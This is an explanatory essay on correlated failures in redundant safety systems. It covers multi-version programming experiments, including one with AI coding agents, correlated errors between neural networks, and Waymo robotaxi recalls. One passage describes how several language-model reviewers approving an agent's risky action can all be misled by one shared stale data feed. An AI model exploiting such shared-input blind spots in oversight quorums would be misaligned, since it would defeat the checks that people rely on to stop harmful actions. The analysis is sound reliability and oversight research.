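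They assumed the worst about the software and assigned its failures to the types of demand on which the other channel was weakest. The shuttle's developers could do the same with a network and a conventional laser-based detector. Suppose rain makes up 2% of inputs, and the detector misses 10% of pedestrians in rain and 0.1% otherwise. The network misses 0.4% overall, but nobody knows in which conditions. If its misses are spread evenly, the pair fails together on about 12 inputs in a million. If they all occur in rain, the figure is 400 in a million. This is the maximum, provided that the detector's miss rate is constant within each condition and the two fail independently there.

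This suits a learned component because developers do not have to know which human categories its errors follow. They need detailed knowledge of the other channel, whose weaknesses engineers are more likely to be able to list. If the detector's miss rate varies within a condition, engineers can use its highest value there and still have a safe limit, although a looser one.

Designers can also train a separate network for each subdomain. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes tests on a small radio-controlled car in which one network decided whether the car was on a straight or a corner, then passed control to a network trained for that part of the track. This worked significantly better than a single network, but the first network sometimes chose the wrong one. In a shuttle, such a selector would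 be a shared source of failure, much like a shared monitor.

### Which assumptions suit trained networks

In the model, each program is either always right or always wrong on a given input. A fixed network that examines single images fits this description. If the system also tracks people from one image to the next, as Uber's did, its answer depends on earlier images too. Littlewood and colleagues avoid this difficulty by treating the whole course of an event as one input, which for the shuttle would be a complete encounter with a pedestrian.

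θ(x) is easier to estimate for networks than for the programs for which Eckhardt and Lee designed the model. Estimating it for ordinary software requires many teams to write the same program, which Littlewood and colleagues consider unrealistic outside experiments. Retraining a network is much cheaper. Developers could train 20 networks from different random starting points and count how many miss a particular pedestrian. If 12 do, θ for that pedestrian is roughly 0.6. Repeating this over a representative set of images would show how much difficulty varies and which images cause most of the joint failures.

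However, such a test covers only the differences between the 20 training runs. If all the runs use the same images, the test does not show what a team with other images would have achieved.

Shared training data also breaks the assumption of independent development, which makes joint failure more likely than the formula predicts. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a collection of street images has no images taken in low sun. Networks trained without such images miss 59% of pedestrians in low sun, and those trained with them miss 1%, so θ averages 0.3. If two teams use separate collections, their networks both miss a given pedestrian in low sun with probability 0.3², or 9%. If the teams share one collection, the probability is half of 0.59² plus half of 0.01², or about 17%, even though each network's average miss rate is still 30%.

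The same reasoning applies to shared labelling rules, or to two networks that start from the same pretrained model. Separate data may not remove the correlation either, as Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) found in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test*.

The Eckhardt–Lee and Littlewood–Miller formulas describe the average over all the pairs that a process might produce, but a shuttle carries only one pair. Its networks may fail on entirely different pedestrians or on exactly the same ones. The formulas help developers choose a process, but developers still have to test the pair it produces and retest it after each update. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that classifies computer traffic as clean or hostile. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but of 170,603 test cases, it misclassified 784 that it had previously got right.

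Verification itself can make channels more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how correcting faults makes each program more reliable but may leave the programs less diverse. If both of the shuttle's teams correct their networks against the same ODD test images, both networks should improve, and joint failures may well fall too. But both networks' remaining errors will tend to lie in whatever those shared images left out. Separate test sets would make it less likely that both networks keep the same gap. The teams could still measure how often the networks fail together by using a common set that neither had trained on.

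## What experiments and robotaxi fleets show about joint failures inside the domain

Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts that separately developed programs will tend to fail together more often than they would by chance, but not how much more often. Knight and Leveson measured this in an experiment, published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

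Knight and Leveson had 27 students at universities in Virginia and California each write their own version of the same program, part of a simple anti-missile system. The program takes a set of radar points, checks 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss their work. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each version so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a well-tested reference program. A version failed on an input if any of these results was wrong.

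Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number of inputs with two or more failures would have been about 127, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) on the software engineering blog Shape of Code.

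In the published counts, a single program failed an average of 702 times in a million. Two programs picked at random both failed about 13 times in a million, compared with 0.4 if their failures had been independent. For a system that is safe whenever either program is right, adding a second program would therefore have cut failures by a factor of about 54, rather than the factor of about 1,900 expected under independence.

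Some pairs were far worse than the average. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and a California program failed on all of them. Other pairs failed almost independently. The least reliable program failed 9,656 times and a Virginia program failed 1,149 times, but they shared only 15 failures, compared with the 11 expected by chance.

Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Knight and Leveson believed that none of the shared faults came from ambiguities or deficiencies in the specification, which researchers had already debugged in an earlier experiment. The programs failed together on the kind of inputs they were written to handle, inside a clearly defined domain.

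The Knight and Leveson experiment covered only one small problem, and the longest program had 1,004 lines. Some supporters of multi-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original paper concluded only that redundant programs may be less reliable than they would be if their failures were independent, which does not mean that they are useless.

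### The same program from AI coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents, which are language models that can write and run code. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 acceptance tests.

Of the 48 programs, 27 then got all of the million inputs right. The other 21 form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, often even though different agents had written them in different languages. Many programs computed the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that encloses them.

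Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Most of the expected 115 come from one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times and would often have failed alongside others by chance. This makes the excess look milder than in 1986. Among the 13 Pascal programs alone, there were 419 joint failures, compared with about three expected under independence.

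Ron and colleagues nevertheless conclude that diversity is worth having. They tried every possible group of three programs with a majority vote, and the groups averaged 131 failures, against an average of 387 for single programs. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The benefit is real, but the comparison overstates it because the one poor program accounts for more than half of all the single-program failures. Without that program, the single-program average would be about 173. Majority voting is very good at overriding one bad program, but it did not help with the 419 inputs when two members of a group shared the mistake about circles.

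### Networks trained to differ

The programs in both experiments follow fixed rules, even if a language model wrote them. Gottschalk and colleagues measured the same effect in learned components. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters, or to sort tiny colour photographs into ten classes such as animals and vehicles. The networks in a pair could differ in training images, architecture (one had an extra layer) and the method for choosing random starting values.

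They measured the correlation between the networks' errors, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both networks fail on exactly the same images. If each network fails with probability p, both fail with probability p² + ρp(1 − p), which gives the "both wrong" rows here:

| | Same images, architecture and starting method | All three different |
|---|---|---|
| Letters: correlation | 0.71 | 0.58 |
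| Letters: one network wrong | 8.8% | 10.4% |
| Letters: both wrong | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Photographs: correlation | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Photographs: one network wrong | 28% | 34% |
| Photographs: both wrong | 22% | 26% |

Almost all of the drop in correlation came from using separate training images. Changing the architecture or the initialization method made hardly any difference. But the networks trained on separate images were also less accurate, so joint failures did not fall on letters and rose on photographs. A developer who tracked only correlation would have wrongly concluded that the networks had improved on both.

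Failures were also correlated within the subdomains tested, although the previous section raised the hope that they might be independent within a well-chosen one. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the two networks were. In the most uncertain group, the correlation fell to about 0.25 for the most diverse pairs, which is still too high to treat the errors as independent. In the most confident group, it was essentially 1, so when one network was wrong, the other nearly always was too. Wrong labels in the data might explain part of this, since two good networks would both "fail" on a mislabelled letter, but the study doesn't establish whether they do.

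They also tried training two networks together, with a penalty when one favoured the other's wrong answer. A mild penalty reduced the correlation on letters to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%. An extreme penalty reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but each network's accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. Training networks to differ can therefore help, though not much when they all see the same image.

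On about 4% of letters, all five ordinary networks were wrong. If their errors had been independent, networks with the same error rates would all have been wrong on only five or six letters in a million.

### Different views of the same object

Giving the networks different inputs worked much better. Gottschalk and colleagues took three-dimensional versions of handwritten digits and showed each of five networks a flat projection from a different angle. The average correlation between errors was only about 0.25. The individual networks were only 70% to 82% accurate, but at least one of the five was right 97% of the time.

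This is the study's best result for diversity, and it fits the advice in IEC 61508, whose checklist gives credit for channels that use different physical principles. The failures were still far from independent, because five independent networks with those accuracies would all fail together on about 0.1% of digits, and these did so on about 3%. Some digits are presumably so badly written that no angle helps.

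A second viewing angle only roughly approximates a second kind of sensor. A camera and a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) respond to different properties of a pedestrian, so their errors could be less correlated than errors from two views of one digit. But bad weather could make their errors more correlated. Heavy rain impairs cameras and also voids the guarantee on Vin and colleagues' laser sensor. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that their findings do not carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar.

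Their networks also fail far more often than a pedestrian detector should, and correlations measured at error rates of 10% or 30% may not hold for rare failures. If each of the shuttle's detectors missed one pedestrian in 1,000 and their failures were independent, both would miss about one pedestrian in a million. With a correlation of 0.58, both would miss about 580 in a million. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would count as negligible in most fields, would raise the number from one to about 11.

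Testing each network separately takes far fewer images than testing the pair, but developers must also prove that the correlation is low. Gottschalk and colleagues show that this proof takes about as much data as testing the pair directly, even if the true correlation is zero.

### Different models, same evidence

Language models now review each other's decisions, such as whether an automated agent may delete a copy of a database. A common safeguard is to require approval from several different models. He and Yu (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* that the reviewers often read the same monitoring data, and if the data are out of date, every reviewer may approve for the same wrong reason.

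Their measure is the smallest number of faults that could reach enough reviewers to get an action approved. If five models review each decision, three must approve, and one stale data feed reaches three of them, the measure is one. Adding more reviewers while still requiring three approvals cannot raise it. Under a rule of two approvals out of three, three different models that share one data feed also score one, while a single model run three times on separate evidence scores two.

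That last comparison depends on what analysts count as a fault. It excludes mistakes built into the model, which a model run three times would repeat each time. He and Yu acknowledge this, and their evidence consists of proofs and simulations, so it doesn't show how often real models err together. It does give a reason to trace the inputs as well as the networks. The pairs with high correlations in Gottschalk and colleagues' study were those given the same picture, and the coding agents that shared a mistake had all worked from the same specification.

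### What a fleet of identical cars can show

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, has to report safety defects to NHTSA, and its recalls are some of the best field evidence available. The cars in a fleet run the same software, so they resemble identical channels, although one car is not a backup for another. If two cars make the same mistake in the same situation, a second copy of the software inside the first car would probably not have prevented it. These events cannot show whether a different network would have done better.

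The simplest case happened in Phoenix in December 2023, when two Waymo cars, a few minutes apart, hit the same pickup as a tow truck pulled it backwards and at an angle. In the recall that followed in 2024, Waymo attributed both collisions to a wrong prediction of how the towed vehicle would move, and it corrected the software. The collisions are about as close as one gets on a public road to giving two identical channels the same input. Both cars were in ordinary traffic within Waymo's operating area, which the recall did not change.

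### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars are designed to treat dark signals as four-way stops, and that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm its choice. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion.

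It is easy to see how quickly this can happen. Take 500 cars and a remote team that can answer 20 requests a minute. If each car normally asks once an hour, the team receives about eight requests a minute and copes well. If a blackout makes each moving car ask every 15 minutes, requests start arriving at 33 a minute. Ten minutes later nearly 100 cars are waiting, and a new request takes about five minutes to answer. (These numbers are invented, since Waymo has not published its own.)

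Waymo had designed for this condition, and its driving software largely worked as intended. The shared cause was partly the remote support team, which hardware analysts would recognise as a common component. A test with one dark signal would pass, as would 7,000 such tests run one after another, because the problem was the number of cars that needed help at the same time.

Waymo temporarily stopped its service in the area and told its cars to pull over and park. For the longer term, it kept blackouts in the domain, began giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and revised its emergency procedures.

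### Freeway construction zones

The clearest sequence of repeated failures began in Phoenix in April 2026. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, describes one car on 11 April and five on 19 April that drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

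The recall covered 3,871 cars. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The software remedy was still incomplete when Waymo first filed the report on 17 June. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the new software.

Seven failures in one day look very unlike independent failures. The obvious explanation is that a particular layout of cones misled any car that met it, making it an input with a very high θ, as defined in the previous section. This calls for caution, because Waymo's committee was reviewing clusters of events, so its report would be expected to contain one. The report also leaves out the number of cars that passed the same closures correctly, so nobody can estimate how likely a second car was to fail once the first had.

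Freeways were clearly inside the domain, because the recall applied only to cars that could drive on them without a human driver. A lane closed for construction is harder to classify, because no car should be in one, but a car that uses freeways will keep encountering them. It could be a difficult condition inside the domain, or it could lie outside, in which case the cars failed to detect the domain's boundary. Either reading leads to the same joint failure, because every car used the same software to detect that boundary.

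Closed-lane incidents continued after the June remedy. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's new recall documents list eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. In one incident, which the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates to 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited recurring incursions despite the corrective actions already in place.

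Waymo then stopped all freeway trips, which it had offered in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported the resulting recall on 21 November, along with another about police hand signals. Each recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a lasting remedy for closed lanes, and its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

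Taking the cars off freeways is an effective remedy, like keeping the shuttle in its depot during heavy rain. It works because a map shows exactly where a freeway starts. Excluding only the closed lanes would require the cars to recognise them reliably, which they had failed to do.

The November recalls cover both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system. This does not establish that two different designs shared a fault, because the recall totals do not separate incidents by generation and the two generations may share much of their software.

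### Cars that stopped and then drove on

The hand-signal recall concerns cars that stop when a police officer signals them to but might not stay stopped. *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 界面新闻, reports that the recall applies to cars with software older than an update of 17 September 2026. Rivers notes that Waymo fixed the problem before filing the recall.

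A year earlier, Waymo had a very similar fault with school buses. Its cars stopped, or began to stop, for a bus with flashing red lights but sometimes moved off before the lights went out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the fault to software released on 20 August 2025 and corrected by another release on 5 November. Every car that received the August release had the same fault, so the release was a coupling factor. A test that checked only whether a car stops would have missed both faults.

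Flooded roads led to another recall in May 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road might slow down without stopping. NHTSA records that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy while it developed a permanent one. The cars had been driving in that weather until then, so Waymo narrowed the domain to exclude the hazard.

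The recall reports describe defects and remedies but do not set out Waymo's full ODD, so some of the entries in the middle column are inferences from where and how the cars were operating:

| Event | Inside the domain? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup, 2023 | Yes, ordinary traffic | Changed software |
| School buses, 2025 | Yes, ordinary traffic | Changed software |
| San Francisco blackout, 2025 | Yes, Waymo had designed for dark signals | Brief pause, then changed software and procedures |
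| Flooded roads, 2026 | Yes, until Waymo tightened its weather limits | Narrowed domain at first |
| Construction zones, spring 2026 | Freeways yes, closed lanes unclear | Narrowed domain, then changed software |
| Closed lanes, autumn 2026 | Freeways yes, closed lanes unclear | Narrowed domain |
| Police hand signals, 2026 | Probably, since the cars were built to respond to them | Changed software |

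Recalls record what went wrong and don't measure overall safety. Waymo maintains that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The recalls are more useful for showing what kind of redundancy was needed. In the cases involving school buses, hand signals and floods, the cars had detected the hazard and begun to respond. A second, quite different detector would have passed the same bus or police officer to the same driving software, which would still have moved off too early. Preventing those failures would have taken a second channel for deciding when to go.
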